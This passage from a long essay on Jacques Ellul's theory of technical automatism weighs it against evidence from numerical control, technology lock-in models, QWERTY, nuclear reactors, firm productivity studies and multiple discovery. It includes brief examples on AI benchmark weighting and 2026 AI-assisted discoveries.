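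Noble also recorded a good deal of evidence that record-playback had ordinary technical faults. The system used motors with automatic position control both to record and to play back, so their errors entered twice. It contained about 200 electronic tubes, which worried people who had to keep factory machines running. It could not cut shapes that a machinist was unable to cut, and the Air Force was starting to want such shapes. Holmes said the money ran out before he could build several planned improvements, and that customers hesitated because they never saw a complete system. GE dealt only with machine-tool builders, so many shops that might have wanted the system never heard of it.

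Noble conceded that all this hindered record-playback, but he thought the major obstacle was managers' wish for control. He argued that further work could have removed many of the faults and that most shops did not need what the Air Force needed. He may well be right, but the system was never finished, so no one knows what it would have cost or how well it would have worked. The testimony about control comes largely from GE staff recalling events decades later, some of whom were explaining why their product had not sold.

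According to *David F. Noble* (2011), an obituary from the Society for the History of Technology, most academic reviews of the book were favorable. Merritt Roe Smith admired the research but thought Noble neglected basic chronology and disregarded economic explanations of innovation. The labor historian David Brody agreed with Noble about the importance of workers' control, but called his approach dogmatic and saw a gap between what the military wanted and what corporate industry wanted. That gap matters here because a machine could suit the Air Force by cutting difficult shapes and suit a factory manager by weakening the machinists, so evidence for one motive is not evidence for the other.

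MacKenzie objected more generally to histories of this kind, without naming Noble. Firms pursue profit, he argued, and control over workers is only sometimes a good way to get it. Close supervision costs money, and the technique that gives managers the most control may be poor in other respects. If so, a manager who prefers numerical control because it disciplines workers still has to ask whether the discipline is worth its cost.

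B. Kuttner, president of a tool-and-die company in Michigan, also objected, in a letter to The New York Review of Books in December 1984. He said that small shops had adopted numerical control because it suited batches of 50 to 2,000 parts. Skilled handwork was still more economical for smaller batches, and special-purpose machines were more economical for larger ones. He had never seen the switch to numerical control succeed without an experienced machinist in charge. The journalist James Fallows, who had reviewed Noble's book, doubted Kuttner's claim that about 90% of the machines were in small shops, citing a 1983 survey in which plants with more than a hundred employees had 60% of them.

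Kuttner's letter is useful evidence that numerical control did not always take skill away from workers. It is weaker evidence about why record-playback failed, because he compared numerical control with handwork and special-purpose machines, not with record-playback. Record-playback was also designed for small and medium batches, so his figures don't show which of the two methods was better for such batches.

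Noble showed that engineers had more than one promising way to automate the work, and that people ranked these methods partly by what they wanted from the factory. This refutes the idea that people chose numerical control by measurement alone, though Noble did not prove that record-playback would have been cheaper.

### Who fixes the measure

Ellul can answer much of this by dropping the idea that efficiency picks a method before anyone has chosen an end. He already suggested as much in his 1954 book, where he wrote that "if a desired result is stipulated," people have no choice between technical and nontechnical means. He could add that by the time people compare methods, an institution has usually set the criterion or rivals have forced one on them. A factory manager who faces a wage of 20 and an energy price of 30 didn't set either of them. She compares costs of 240 and 260, and if her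 job is to keep costs down, she has to choose the method that costs 240.

Record-playback was judged by a measure of this sort. Harry Ankeney, of the machine-tool builder Giddings and Lewis, remembered a "mania for accuracy" at the time. People wanted machines ten or twenty times more accurate than the best then available, and they rejected without trial anything that began with a known loss of accuracy. By that standard the rejection was automatic. Ellul's description of the human being as a recording device fits these buyers quite well, even though the standard was a poor guide to what most machine shops needed.

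This version of automatism is much easier to defend. Once people have agreed what to count and how much each thing is worth, and are bound to act on the result, arithmetic determines the method. But then whoever set the measure has made the decision. For boilers, that was Congress, which could have acted in 1837 but waited until 1852. For the most demanding aircraft parts, it was largely the Air Force and its contractors.

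AI benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, work the same way. Suppose one model scores 90 on programming and 60 on medical questions, and another scores 70 and 84. An index that weights the two subjects equally puts the second model ahead, 77 to 75. If programming counts for two-thirds of the index, the first model leads by 80 to about 75. In both cases the ranking follows automatically once the weights are set, so whoever chose the weights decided it. If developers then train models to score well on the index, that person has also influenced which abilities they will try hardest to improve.

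Market prices are a better case for Ellul, because usually no single person sets the wage or the price of electricity, so the measure can be one that nobody chose as a whole. But governments can change it on purpose. A tax of 15 on each megawatt-hour would raise the price of energy from 30 to 45, so that A would cost 290 and B would cost 300. Managers who had used B would switch to A after comparing the costs, but the legislators who passed the tax would have made the choice for them.

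## Whether the more efficient method wins

People can agree on how to rank two methods and still not adopt the better one. Some methods improve as more people use them, so a method with more early users can win out over one that would have been better in the long run. In other cases a method is better from the start, but the people who could use it have never heard of it or don't believe it would be worth adopting. Both situations are a problem for Ellul's view that people have no choice once someone has measured which method is best.

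### Arthur's model of competing technologies

In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), the economist W. Brian Arthur worked out how an early lead can decide which technology people use. Arthur recalls in *Increasing Returns* that four leading journals turned the paper down before the *Economic Journal* published it in 1989.

Economists usually assume diminishing returns. Norway has only so many good sites for hydroelectric dams, so hydropower becomes more expensive as it spreads, and it ends up sharing the market with oil. In Arthur's model, diminishing returns lead to an efficient outcome no matter who happens to choose first. But many technologies have increasing returns. They become more useful as more people adopt them, because engineers learn from experience or users benefit from having the same system as everyone else.

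In the model, two types of users arrive one at a time in random order. Each must immediately replace a worn-out machine with technology A or technology B. A user's gain depends on how many people have already chosen the same technology, and nobody owns either technology. In Arthur's version with two types of users, A and B improve at the same rate. The example below lets B improve faster, as Arthur did in a simpler case with one type.

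With no earlier adopters, R-users value A at 10 and B at 6, while S-users value A at 6 and B at 10. For both types of user, each earlier adopter of A adds 1 to the value of A, and each earlier adopter of B adds 1.5 to the value of B. The table gives the next user's payoff from each technology if all earlier users chose that technology.

| Earlier adopters | R-user takes A | R-user takes B | S-user takes A | S-user takes B |
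|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 6 | 6 | 10 |
| 5 | 15 | 13.5 | 11 | 17.5 |
| 8 | 18 | 18 | 14 | 22 |
| 100 | 110 | 156 | 106 | 160 |

Suppose the first five arrivals are R-users, who all take A. If an S-user comes next, she gets 11 from A and only 10 from B, which still has no adopters, so she takes A as well. Everyone after her also takes A, because it keeps improving while B stays the same. Each person picks the technology that is better for them at the time, but after 100 adoptions A gives an R-user 110, whereas B would have given 156 if the same hundred people had chosen it.

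B needs a smaller early lead than A to lock in. Three S-users at the start are enough, because the next R-user then gets 10.5 from B and 10 from A. If each arrival is equally likely to be of either type, and people who are indifferent keep to their original preference, B wins about 82% of the time and A about 18%. The technology with more potential usually wins in this example, but even someone who knows all the payoffs can't be sure beforehand that it will.

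An engineer who compared the two after 100 people had adopted A would find that A gives an R-user 110 and B gives 6. She would be right to recommend A, and Ellul could say that she had merely recorded a result. But A is that far ahead only because people adopted it. In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In*, the social scientist Scott Page writes that economists thought markets choose the best technology and that Arthur made this view conditional. Ellul's view needs the same condition. In his own example of French television, the 625-line standard won because other countries already used it.

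### Foresight and subsidies

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995), objected that such models leave out people who can foresee what is coming and profit from it. Suppose a company owned B and knew how fast it would improve. Even if the first three arrivals were R-users, the company could win them over by paying slightly more than 4, 2.5 and 1. B would then be the better choice for everyone who came later, and the company could recover its money by raising the price. If it waited until 100 people had adopted A, subsidizing the next 70 R-users would cost it about 3,660 in total.

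For Liebowitz and Margolis, a lock-in is remediable only if someone knew, or could have found out, about a feasible and worthwhile change, and people still failed to make it. If nobody knew that method B would improve faster than method A, people may come to regret choosing A, but they made no avoidable mistake. There is also nothing to remedy if changing to B would cost more than it is worth. They expected remediable lock-ins to be rare, because whoever notices one can usually make money by organizing the change.

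This distinction matters to a government deciding whether to intervene. It matters less for Ellul's claim, because people end up with the less efficient method whether or not anyone could have prevented it. He could reply that A was the best method available to each user, but that doesn't defend his 1977 claim, which is about where the process ends up.

Liebowitz and Margolis give a good example of buyers overcoming an early lead. Sony began selling its Betamax video recorder in 1975 and had the American market almost to itself for nearly two years. In 1977 RCA introduced machines in the rival VHS format, which used a larger cassette and could record for four hours, compared with two for Betamax. Within months VHS was outselling Betamax. The economic historian Douglas Puffert adds that manufacturers and distributors increasingly backed VHS because they saw others doing so. Their support added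 to the lead of the format that most buyers preferred anyway.

### Enriched uranium

Ellul's example of nuclear power is a harder case. His claim that only enriched uranium was suitable for producing electricity is false if taken literally, because Canada has run power plants on natural uranium for decades. Most reactors use ordinary water, or light water, to cool the fuel and slow the neutrons that keep the reaction going. Light water absorbs so many neutrons that these reactors need enriched uranium. Canada's plants use heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen and absorbs far fewer neutrons, so they can run on natural uranium.

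He might still be right that light water was the better technology. The economist Robin Cowan argued in 1990 that it came to dominate largely because the US Navy had adopted it early for submarines. As Puffert summarizes the argument, the government then rushed the design into civilian use to demonstrate peaceful uses of nuclear technology during the Cold War. Engineers gained experience with light water, which made it the sensible choice for the next reactor. Cowan thought other designs might have turned out better with the same development.

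*Innovation Pathway Study* (Gillespie, Johnson and colleagues, 2016), a history written for the US Department of Energy, gives more credit to the technology. It found that light-water reactors were the most economical and reliable in both the experiments and the demonstration plants of the Atomic Energy Commission, which then ran American nuclear research. A sodium-graphite plant at Hallam, Nebraska, had equipment failures. An organic-cooled reactor at Piqua, Ohio, did not sustain a chain reaction until two years after it was completed. Two heavy-water projects had delays and operating problems.

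Some of this difference may reflect light water's head start. The Commission had both main types of light-water reactor running by 1953, but its first experimental heavy-water reactor did not start up until 1960. But starting early did not guarantee success. The first reactor to generate electricity, in 1951, was a sodium-cooled breeder. Its core melted in 1955, and a larger breeder built for Detroit Edison had a meltdown in 1966.

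The same history makes it unlikely that electric utilities simply registered which reactor was best. The Commission had narrowed the choice of reactors before commercial competition began. In 1963 General Electric began selling complete light-water plants at a fixed price, and Westinghouse soon did the same. Both companies lost heavily on these plants, but utilities ordered 44 more without a fixed price in the year and a half after the offers ended. By the time the first full-scale commercial plants were running, utilities had ordered 70 gigawatts of capacity. They had almost no operating results to compare and consistently underestimated the plants' costs.

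The fixed prices worked much like the subsidies that Liebowitz and Margolis describe. But General Electric and Westinghouse could offer them because they could bear losses that other manufacturers could not. Such a subsidy helps whichever technology has a rich sponsor, which may not be the one with the most potential.

The cost figures also raise a difficulty for Cowan's account, in which experience made light-water plants cheaper. According to Gillespie and colleagues, the average real cost of plants begun in 1974 and 1975 was 440% higher than that of plants begun in 1966 and 1967. Longer construction times, larger and more complex designs and new safety rules all probably contributed, so engineers may still have learned from experience even though total costs rose. Light water did best in the American trials, but nobody knows how heavy water would have done there with equal support.

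### Keyboards and coal wagons

The economic historian Paul David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, made the typewriter keyboard the most famous example of lock-in. Christopher Sholes rearranged the keys of his machine to stop the typebars from jamming, and Remington took over manufacturing in 1873. At the start of the 1880s, the United States probably had no more than about 5,000 of these machines. Rivals were appearing with other mechanisms and keyboards, including one whose home row held ten letters that can spell more than 70% of English words.

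Then touch typing arrived in the late 1880s, and its inventors designed it for QWERTY. Offices bought QWERTY machines because trained typists knew them, and typists learned QWERTY because offices had the machines. Typists could not easily relearn their skill, but manufacturers could change their keys cheaply, so between 1895 and 1905 the main makers of rival machines began to offer QWERTY too.

David thought the lock-in to QWERTY was still costing people a lot. He cited US Navy experiments from the 1940s with the keyboard August Dvorak patented in 1932. Typists who switched to it supposedly recovered the cost of retraining within ten days of full-time work. If that were true, almost every office in the country was passing up an easy profit, and the lock-in was remediable.

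In 1990, Liebowitz and Margolis found that the most dramatic claims for Dvorak rested on dubious experiments. The studies they preferred suggested that retraining would never be worthwhile, and put Dvorak's advantage at 2% to 6% at most. Puffert reports that Donald Norman, an expert on ergonomics, estimates the advantage at about 10%. Puffert accepts that typists would lose more than they gained by switching, but thinks people use a somewhat less efficient keyboard for historical reasons.

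Galbraith and Kay (2025), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, deny that QWERTY was an accident. On the early machines, neighboring typebars tended to jam when a typist used them one after the other. Mark Twain's *Life on the Mississippi*, which has about 145,000 words, contains only 146 letter pairs that would use neighboring typebars under QWERTY, but 2,358 under Dvorak's arrangement. This is strong evidence that QWERTY suited the machine Sholes was building, but much weaker evidence about computer keyboards, which have no typebars. A method that was efficient when people adopted it can remain in use long after the reason for it has gone.

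Britain's coal wagons wasted much more than the few percent that Ellul could fairly dismiss. British railways kept hauling coal in small, antiquated wagons until the mid-twentieth century. The historian Peter Scott, whose work Puffert reports, calculated that modern wagons under the railways' control would have cut operating costs by about 56% and earned society about 24% a year on the investment. But many wagons belonged to the collieries, and the railways had to carry them at set rates or compensate the owners. A railway would also have saved little until most of the old wagons were gone.

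Another historian, Van Vleck, defended the small wagons because they allowed small deliveries, but Scott found that few customers benefited from these. A much cheaper method was known for decades, but it replaced the small wagons only after the government nationalized the railways and the mines. This looks like a remediable lock-in, although Scott did not estimate whether the gains would have justified the cost of changing the property rights.

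### Better methods that firms neglect

Lock-in doesn't explain why a firm neglects a method it could adopt on its own. In *What Determines Productivity?* (2011), the economist Chad Syverson compared plants within narrowly defined American manufacturing industries. A plant at the 90th percentile of productivity made almost twice as much from the same measured inputs as one at the 10th percentile. In China and India, Chang-Tai Hsieh and Peter Klenow found average ratios of more than five to one.

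Some of this gap comes from how economists measure productivity. They often use sales to measure output, so a plant that can charge more looks more productive, and they can't fully account for the quality of workers and machines. But large gaps remain when they count physical units of simple products such as concrete. Many plants that need nearly twice the inputs for the same output survive for years, even though they are close to using a dominated method. Nobody should choose such a method if Ellul's comparison with three and four holds.

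Nicholas Bloom and colleagues tested whether poor management was part of the reason in *Does Management Matter?* (2013). They recruited 17 cotton-weaving firms near Mumbai, and consultants spent a month assessing how the firms ran their plants. In 14 plants belonging to 11 randomly chosen firms, the consultants then spent four months helping managers introduce up to 38 practices, such as recording defects, maintaining machines on a schedule and keeping track of yarn stocks. Six plants in the other six firms received only the assessment, for comparison.

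Productivity in the plants that received the extra help rose by 17% in the first year. Bloom and colleagues estimated that annual profits rose by roughly $300,000 a plant. The firms got the advice free, but even at commercial rates of about $250,000 a plant, it could have paid for itself in about a year. Since chance determined which firms got the help, the gain can't be due to better managers seeking it out. But with only 17 firms, the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

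These practices had been standard in American, European and Japanese factories for decades. The researchers found that the Indian firms had not adopted them mainly because they lacked information. Owners had never heard of some practices. They knew of others, such as recording defects, but doubted that these would be profitable, in some cases because their cloth was already as good as that of other local mills. Competition put little pressure on them. Tariffs kept out foreign cloth, and owners trusted only relatives with senior positions, so a well-run firm could not grow much faster than its family could supply managers.

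Bloom and colleagues returned to the firms about nine years after the experiment (*Do Management Interventions Last?*, 2020). The plants had dropped about half of the adopted practices, often because a manager had left or the directors were short of time. They were still clearly better managed than the comparison plants, and the practices had spread to other plants in the same firms, but few had spread to other firms. Ellul held that technical progress within a civilization is irreversible. Managers here gave up useful methods within a decade, though the methods survived elsewhere.

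### When the choice is nearly automatic

Automatism remains only as a tendency for better methods to spread, which is strong under some conditions and weak under others. It is strong when people can see the results and switch without waiting for anyone else. Someone buying a video recorder in 1977 could easily compare two hours of recording time with four. The owners of the Indian mills could not make a similar comparison because they did not record defects and had never seen their own plants run differently.

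The tendency is also stronger when people lose by ignoring a better method. Syverson studied ready-mixed concrete, which trucks can't carry far before it hardens, so each plant competes mainly with its neighbors. He found fewer plants with very low productivity where many plants were close together and builders could easily change supplier. Builders only had to buy from the cheaper plant, without knowing how any of the plants were run.

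When the value of a method depends on how many others use it, people may have as little choice as Ellul said, but for a different reason. Puffert describes farmers who could control pests partly with predatory insects instead of relying on chemicals. Pesticide often drifts from neighboring fields and kills the insects, so the method works only if all the farms in an area adopt it, and persuading everyone can be too difficult. A farmer who wants to stop spraying may therefore have to continue, even if the whole district would be better off without the chemicals.

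## Inventions made independently by several people

Ellul had to explain where new methods come from, as well as whether people adopt them. His best evidence was multiple discovery, in which two or more people or teams independently make the same discovery or invention. If two inventors build the same machine without knowing of each other, neither was indispensable, since the other would have built it anyway. This suggests that inventions follow from the state of technique at the time, and that it hardly matters who the inventors are.

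Ellul gave the example of nuclear research, which he thought had reached almost the same point in Germany, Norway, the Soviet Union, the United States and France by 1939. In his account, the Americans moved ahead because Germany invaded Norway and France and later collapsed, while the Soviet Union lacked means and raw materials. The example fits the physics better than the bomb, because physicists in several countries were at nearly the same stage and no single one of them was essential. Building a bomb, however, took a government willing to pay for it. Ellul conceded a few pages later that the state was "certainly the deciding factor in atomic research", and that without its support all of this research would have stopped, including the peaceful part.

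### Lists of multiples

In 1922, the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published the classic list of 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people made independently at about the same time. According to AcaWiki's summary of their paper, *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, they concluded that an invention is inevitable once its preconditions exist and doesn't depend on any single inventor.

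A list of multiples can't support that conclusion, because it leaves out everything that only one person invented. The 148 cases could be most of the inventions of their time or a tiny fraction. The economist Matt Clancy points out in *How common is independent discovery?* that such lists show only that multiples are possible. Famous inventions also attract historians and lawsuits, so their second inventors are more likely to appear in the record.

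In 1961 Robert Merton, the American sociologist who later wrote the foreword to the English edition of Ellul's book, studied 264 multiples, discoveries made independently by more than one person. He argued that multiples are the normal case. *Classics in Historiography of Science* quotes his view that singletons, the discoveries made only once, are "the residual cases, requiring special explanation". He thought many singletons would have been multiples if other scientists had not heard the news and stopped. One of his arguments for multiples being normal, which the historian John Hedley Brooke counts among the more plausible, is that scientists worry so much about priority because they expect rivals to make the same discovery. Merton also cited Henry Cavendish, who left many discoveries unpublished that other people later made again.

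Some singletons would surely have become multiples if other scientists had not heard of the discovery and stopped work. But if any singleton can be explained this way, no singleton can count against the theory. Merton himself called his hypothesis "apparently incorrigible", in a passage that *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics* (2014) quotes. A fair test would need scientists who kept working without hearing what others had found.

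Merton (1963) was more cautious than Ellul about inevitability. He wrote in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* that discoveries are inevitable only under conditions that nobody had identified well. Historians count the scientists who solved a problem but usually don't know how many others tried and failed. The number of people searching, and so the chance of success, depends partly on funding decisions. If a funding agency avoided duplication by paying only one team, the discovery might become "anything but inevitable", at least for some time. Merton also kept a role for genius. Others would eventually have made a great scientist's discoveries, but it would have taken a considerable number of them to replace that one person.

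### Celebrated inventions

In *The Myth of the Sole Inventor*, Mark Lemley (2011), a law professor at Stanford, examined the inventions that American schoolchildren learn to credit to one person and concluded that nearly all of them had several inventors at about the same time. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both filed papers for a telephone on the same day in 1876, before Bell had a working one. The US Supreme Court found that Samuel Morse and three Europeans had invented the telegraph so close together in time that nobody could fairly accuse any of them of copying. William Sawyer and Albon Man had patented an incandescent lamp before Thomas Edison found that bamboo made a better filament. Lemley added that inventions that truly had only one inventor often came from an accident or a mistake in an experiment.

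In several of his cases, inventors built on one another's work rather than duplicating it. Morse knew of Joseph Henry's electromagnets and used them. Bell began his experiments after hearing about an apparatus built by the physicist Hermann von Helmholtz. These cases are good evidence against the idea that inventions come from lone geniuses. But if Morse needed Henry's magnets, the cases don't show that Henry was dispensable.

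In *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*, Brian Potter (2025) took about 190 important inventions from 1800 to 1970 from a Wikipedia timeline that wasn't compiled to show multiple invention, and looked for other inventors of each. For 105 of them he found another plausible effort, even if only a workable description. For 72, or 38%, more than one effort succeeded or came close. Seven men in four countries, unknown to one another, each discovered stainless steel. Potter had to make many judgment calls, and his results apply only to inventions important enough for historians to write about.

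Potter's figures also bear on Ellul's claim that the individual's role in technical progress keeps shrinking. If that were true, multiples should have become more common as technique accumulated. Potter found that their rate hardly changed between 1800 and 1970, and that the rate of multiple successes may even have fallen in the twentieth century. The numbers for each decade are small, so he could have missed a modest rise.

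### A model of chance

The historian of science Derek de Solla Price and the psychologist Dean Simonton showed that chance alone could produce many multiples. Suppose a field contains a stock of possible discoveries, and scientists' successful attempts fall on them at random. If there are on average μ successful attempts for each possible discovery, the Poisson distribution gives the share of discoveries that exactly k people make:

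P(k) = μᵏ e^(−μ) / k!

The table applies the formula to four averages. The last column leaves out the discoveries that nobody makes, since historians can't count those.

| Average discoverers (μ) | Never made | Made once | Made more than once | Multiples among discoveries made |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 94% | 6% | 0.2% | 3% |
| 1 | 37% | 37% | 26% | 42% |
| 2 | 14% | 27% | 59% | 69% |
| 4.6 | 1% | 5% | 94% | 95% |

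With an average of one discoverer per possible discovery, scientists would miss more than a third of what they could have found, even though 42% of known discoveries would be multiples. A historian might conclude from that 42% that discovery is inevitable. For scientists to miss only 1%, about 95% of known discoveries would have to be multiples. Potter's 38% corresponds to an average of about 0.9, which would mean that inventors missed about 41% of the inventions of that kind.

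That last figure depends on the model's assumption that all possible discoveries are equally likely. Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, examined four collections of multiples, including Merton's 264 cases and 1,434 that Simonton had gathered. In all four, a few discoveries had far more discoverers than a Poisson distribution would produce. This could happen if some problems attract many more capable people than others.

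Suppose that 100 problems attract an average of 3 successful attempts each, and 900 others attract an average of 0.05. Scientists would then leave about 5 of the 100 and 856 of the 900 unsolved. More than half of the discoveries they did make would still be made independently by two or more people.

The basic model also leaves out Merton's point that people stop when they hear that someone else has succeeded. Simonton later ran simulations that included such communication. The different versions produced the same distribution of multiples but different numbers of discoveries that nobody ever made. Counting multiples therefore can't establish how many discoveries people miss. Li and colleagues nevertheless take the frequency of multiples as support for the view that breakthroughs are inevitable, which goes beyond what their counts can show.

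### Rates in papers and patents

The closest thing to a complete count comes from structural biology. Biologists who work out a protein's three-dimensional shape usually deposit their model in a shared database, which keeps it confidential until they publish. The economists Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein could therefore see when two teams had been working independently on closely related proteins. Clancy reports that this happened for 2.9% of proteins between 1999 and 2017.

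An older survey gives a similar figure. In 1966 the sociologist Warren Hagstrom asked 1,947 academic scientists whether anyone had ever published their results before they could. Of these, 63% said this had happened at least once in their careers, and 1.2% said it had already happened to their current project. Clancy doubled the 1.2% to about 2.5% per project, assuming that these projects were half finished on average.

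He then estimated what would happen if the original discoverer gave up. If somebody else has a 2% to 3% chance of publishing the result in any year, the chance that nobody does within twenty years is between 54% and 67%. With a 10% chance each year, it is 12%. These figures assume that the annual chance stays constant. It might rise as related knowledge accumulates, as Ellul would expect, or fall as researchers move on to other subjects.

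The higher rate may be realistic for important work. Hill and Stein used information available in advance to predict how many citations a protein's structure would earn, and found that more teams worked on the proteins with higher predictions. The most popular group of proteins drew almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group. Clancy concludes that discoveries people can recognize as important in advance probably have several potential discoverers, while most others don't. This would explain why Potter's rate for famous inventions is much higher than the rate for proteins. It also limits Ellul's claim to problems that many people already want to solve.

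Other records are less complete. Michaël Bikard, who studies innovation, identified 10,927 pairs of biomedical papers that later authors repeatedly cited in the same parentheses, a sign that both papers reported the same finding. His method works only for papers with enough citations, so the number of pairs doesn't give a rate. For patents, Clancy compared 1,329 American rulings on who had invented something first with about 6.3 million patents, a rate of only 0.02%. Bikard told INSEAD Knowledge that several teams can share credit for a scientific discovery but not for a technological invention. A second inventor may therefore leave little trace in the patent record.

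Citation counts can hide co-discoverers too. Kim, Kojaku and Ahn (2025), in *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness*, examined a common index that rates a paper as a breakthrough when later papers cite it without citing the work it drew on. If one co-discoverer's paper cites the other's, that citation alone can move the citing paper from the top of the scale to the bottom. Kim and colleagues built a measure that uses the wider network of citations. The ten papers on which the two measures disagreed most were all connected with simultaneous breakthroughs, though in some cases a single team had split its finding between two papers.

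### The same invention, and independent inventors

Whether two people made "the same" invention depends on how broadly one describes it. In 1936 the logician Alonzo Church published a precise account of what it means to compute something, and Alan Turing soon published another. The two accounts define the same set of computable functions. But Church's was a notation for defining functions, while Turing's described an imaginary machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape, which is far closer to a design for a computer. Li and colleagues count the pair as a multiple and suggest that science would still have advanced if Church's framework had prevailed. It probably would have, though perhaps with different machines or programming languages.

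Independence is just as hard to establish. Charles Goodyear and Thomas Hancock both developed ways to harden rubber with sulfur, but Potter notes that Hancock apparently started only after obtaining a sample of Goodyear's rubber and working out how it was made. Li and colleagues write that Rosalind Franklin and Raymond Gosling proposed the double helix of DNA independently of James Watson and Francis Crick, but Watson and Crick had seen X-ray data from Franklin's laboratory before they finished their model.

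Shared training is less of a problem for Ellul's argument than a clue from another inventor's work. If two chemists reach the same result because they studied the same textbooks, the state of technique explains their success, as Ellul said it would. But if one succeeds because he has seen the other's sample, the invention may still have depended on the first chemist.

A dispute in 2026 concerned whether two similar findings were independent. In September, Anthropic said that about 950 agents running its Claude model had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defense system that biologists adapted for editing genes. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who had done doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, told CNN that it was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work his team had shared with Claude. CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led'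 CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (October 2026) reported that he did not allege deliberate copying. He thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. The New York Times's *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (September 2026) reported Anthropic's statement that it did not train Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team could not read them. If Anthropic is right, these could be independent discoveries. But if information did pass from Copenhagen to Anthropic, the two findings are one discovery, and their similarity is no evidence that it was inevitable.

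In a joint statement on December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods, so outsiders can't yet tell how closely the two findings match. If the findings do match, neither company was necessary to the discovery once both had models this capable. Both could draw on the same published mathematics, which is the kind of common cause Ellul had in mind. But they still had to decide what to do afterwards, and they chose to tell the US government first, keep the details secret and bring forward their own move to newer encryption standards.

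### Who, when and whether

Independent invention by several people is good evidence that a particular inventor was replaceable. It is weaker evidence about when the invention would have appeared without that person, and weaker still about whether it would have appeared at all. If two teams succeeded a month apart, the invention would have arrived a month later without the first team, but it might have taken decades longer without either.

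Which inventor comes first can also matter. Lemley reports that James Watt's broad patents pushed rivals to look for other kinds of steam engine, and that one of these made steam power practical. He also reports that the Wright brothers used patent lawsuits to hold back better airplanes than their own for more than ten years. Without the Wrights, someone else would probably have flown soon after 1903, and that inventor might not have sued.

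Some long delays between an idea and its use fit Ellul's view well. The physicist Julius Lilienfeld filed a patent for a kind of transistor in 1926, more than twenty years before Bell Labs tried to patent one. Potter thinks Lilienfeld almost certainly could not have built a working device with the materials of his time. The idea was of little use until other techniques had advanced.

Wars come closer to testing Merton's theory, because they keep scientists on opposing sides from hearing about each other's work. If most singletons would have been multiples had news of them not spread, cutting off the news should lead both sides to make the same discoveries. During the First World War, journals from enemy countries arrived more than a year late, and scientists' citations of recent work from the other side fell by 85%. The economists Alessandro Iaria, Carlo Schwarz and Fabian Waldinger compared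 the titles of papers from the two sides. According to Clancy, the titles grew less alike each year until the war ended, so the two sides seem to have moved toward different subjects. But titles only roughly show what people discovered, and the separation was short.

The Cold War lasted much longer. Soviet mathematicians around Andrei Kolmogorov and his student Vladimir Arnold developed fields in which Americans did far less than the size of their profession would suggest. When contact improved, the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis asked a Soviet colleague about a problem that had stumped him for twenty years. He had already asked everyone in America who might know the answer, but Soviet mathematicians had done a lot of work on such problems. American mathematicians would have needed no special equipment or materials to do the same work.

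The effect on mathematics as a whole is less clear. Clancy notes that the number of papers and citations changed little after the Soviet Union collapsed. Perhaps the most important ideas had already crossed the border, or mathematicians on both sides had found them independently.

Societies that had little or no contact differed even more. The blogger criticalmaas, in *No True Scotland*, mentions Cahokia, a Native American city near present-day St. Louis whose people built a complex, hierarchical society without writing. A defender of inevitability could reply that Cahokia was not a truly technological civilization, but if a society must have writing and other familiar techniques to count as one, then all such civilizations converge on those techniques by definition. Cahokia is still a weak guide to modern research, because researchers in thousands of laboratories now read the same journals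 and often look for the same things.

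## Small anonymous improvements and individual inventors

Ellul thought that most technical progress comes from small, anonymous improvements. His examples included the steam engine and the factory suggestion box. He concluded that "literally anyone can do the job, provided he is trained to it", and that in future people would contribute only through their "commonest and lowest nature". This conclusion goes further than the evidence from independent inventions, which suggests at most that a second capable inventor was often available.

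Ellul treated two claims about technical improvement as one. The first is that it is dispersed, meaning that many people each add a little, and the second is that it is undirected, meaning that nobody decides what to improve. Improvement can be dispersed but directed, as when a firm pays a thousand engineers to save fuel, and Ellul's examples are often of this kind. In one, managers put up a suggestion box and ask workers to look for faults. In another, thousands of teachers refine their methods after initiators such as Maria Montessori have given the general direction.

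### Ships, rayon and gasoline

Almost twenty years before Ellul, the American sociologist S. C. Gilfillan argued that technical improvement is dispersed. In *Inventing the Ship* (1935), he traced the ship from the dugout canoe to the motor vessel and concluded that an important invention is a long accumulation of small details. But a historian who looks closely enough can divide any change into smaller ones. Cost records are better evidence because they let economists estimate how much each change saved.

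The chemical company DuPont gave the economist Samuel Hollander thirty years of records. In *The Sources of Increased Efficiency* (1965), he used them to work out why rayon, an artificial fiber, had become cheaper to make. He classed a technical change as minor if it was a fairly simple development of existing methods, however much it saved. In most of the plants, minor changes accounted for well over half of the savings from technical change. Many of these minor changes came from engineers who dealt with the plants' everyday problems.

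John Enos found something similar in oil refining when he studied cracking, which breaks heavy oil into lighter products such as gasoline. He measured the savings from introducing new processes separately from the savings refiners made by improving them afterwards. New processes cut costs by about 1.5% a year on average, and later improvements by about 4.5%. At those rates, new processes alone would take about 46 years to halve costs, and improvements alone about 15 years.

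These figures support Ellul on dispersal, but they understate how much the large steps mattered. Suppose an old process makes gasoline at a cost of 100 and nobody can improve it further. A new process starts at 98, and twenty years of small changes bring it down to 50. Counted separately, the new process saved 2 and the small changes saved 48, but without the new process the cost would still be 100.

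Rayon and gasoline are also poor evidence that improvement is undirected, because DuPont and the refiners employed engineers to reduce costs and could have assigned them other work.

### Furnaces and pumping engines

Improvements that no single firm controlled are a better test of self-augmentation. In 1983 the economic historian Robert Allen described how ironmasters in the Cleveland district of northeast England reduced the fuel their blast furnaces used. Between the 1850s and the 1870s, they increased furnace height from about 50 feet to 80 feet or more, and the temperature of the incoming air from about 600°F to 1,400°F. In what Allen called collective invention, firms openly shared their designs and results, and the next firm to build a furnace took these changes a little further.

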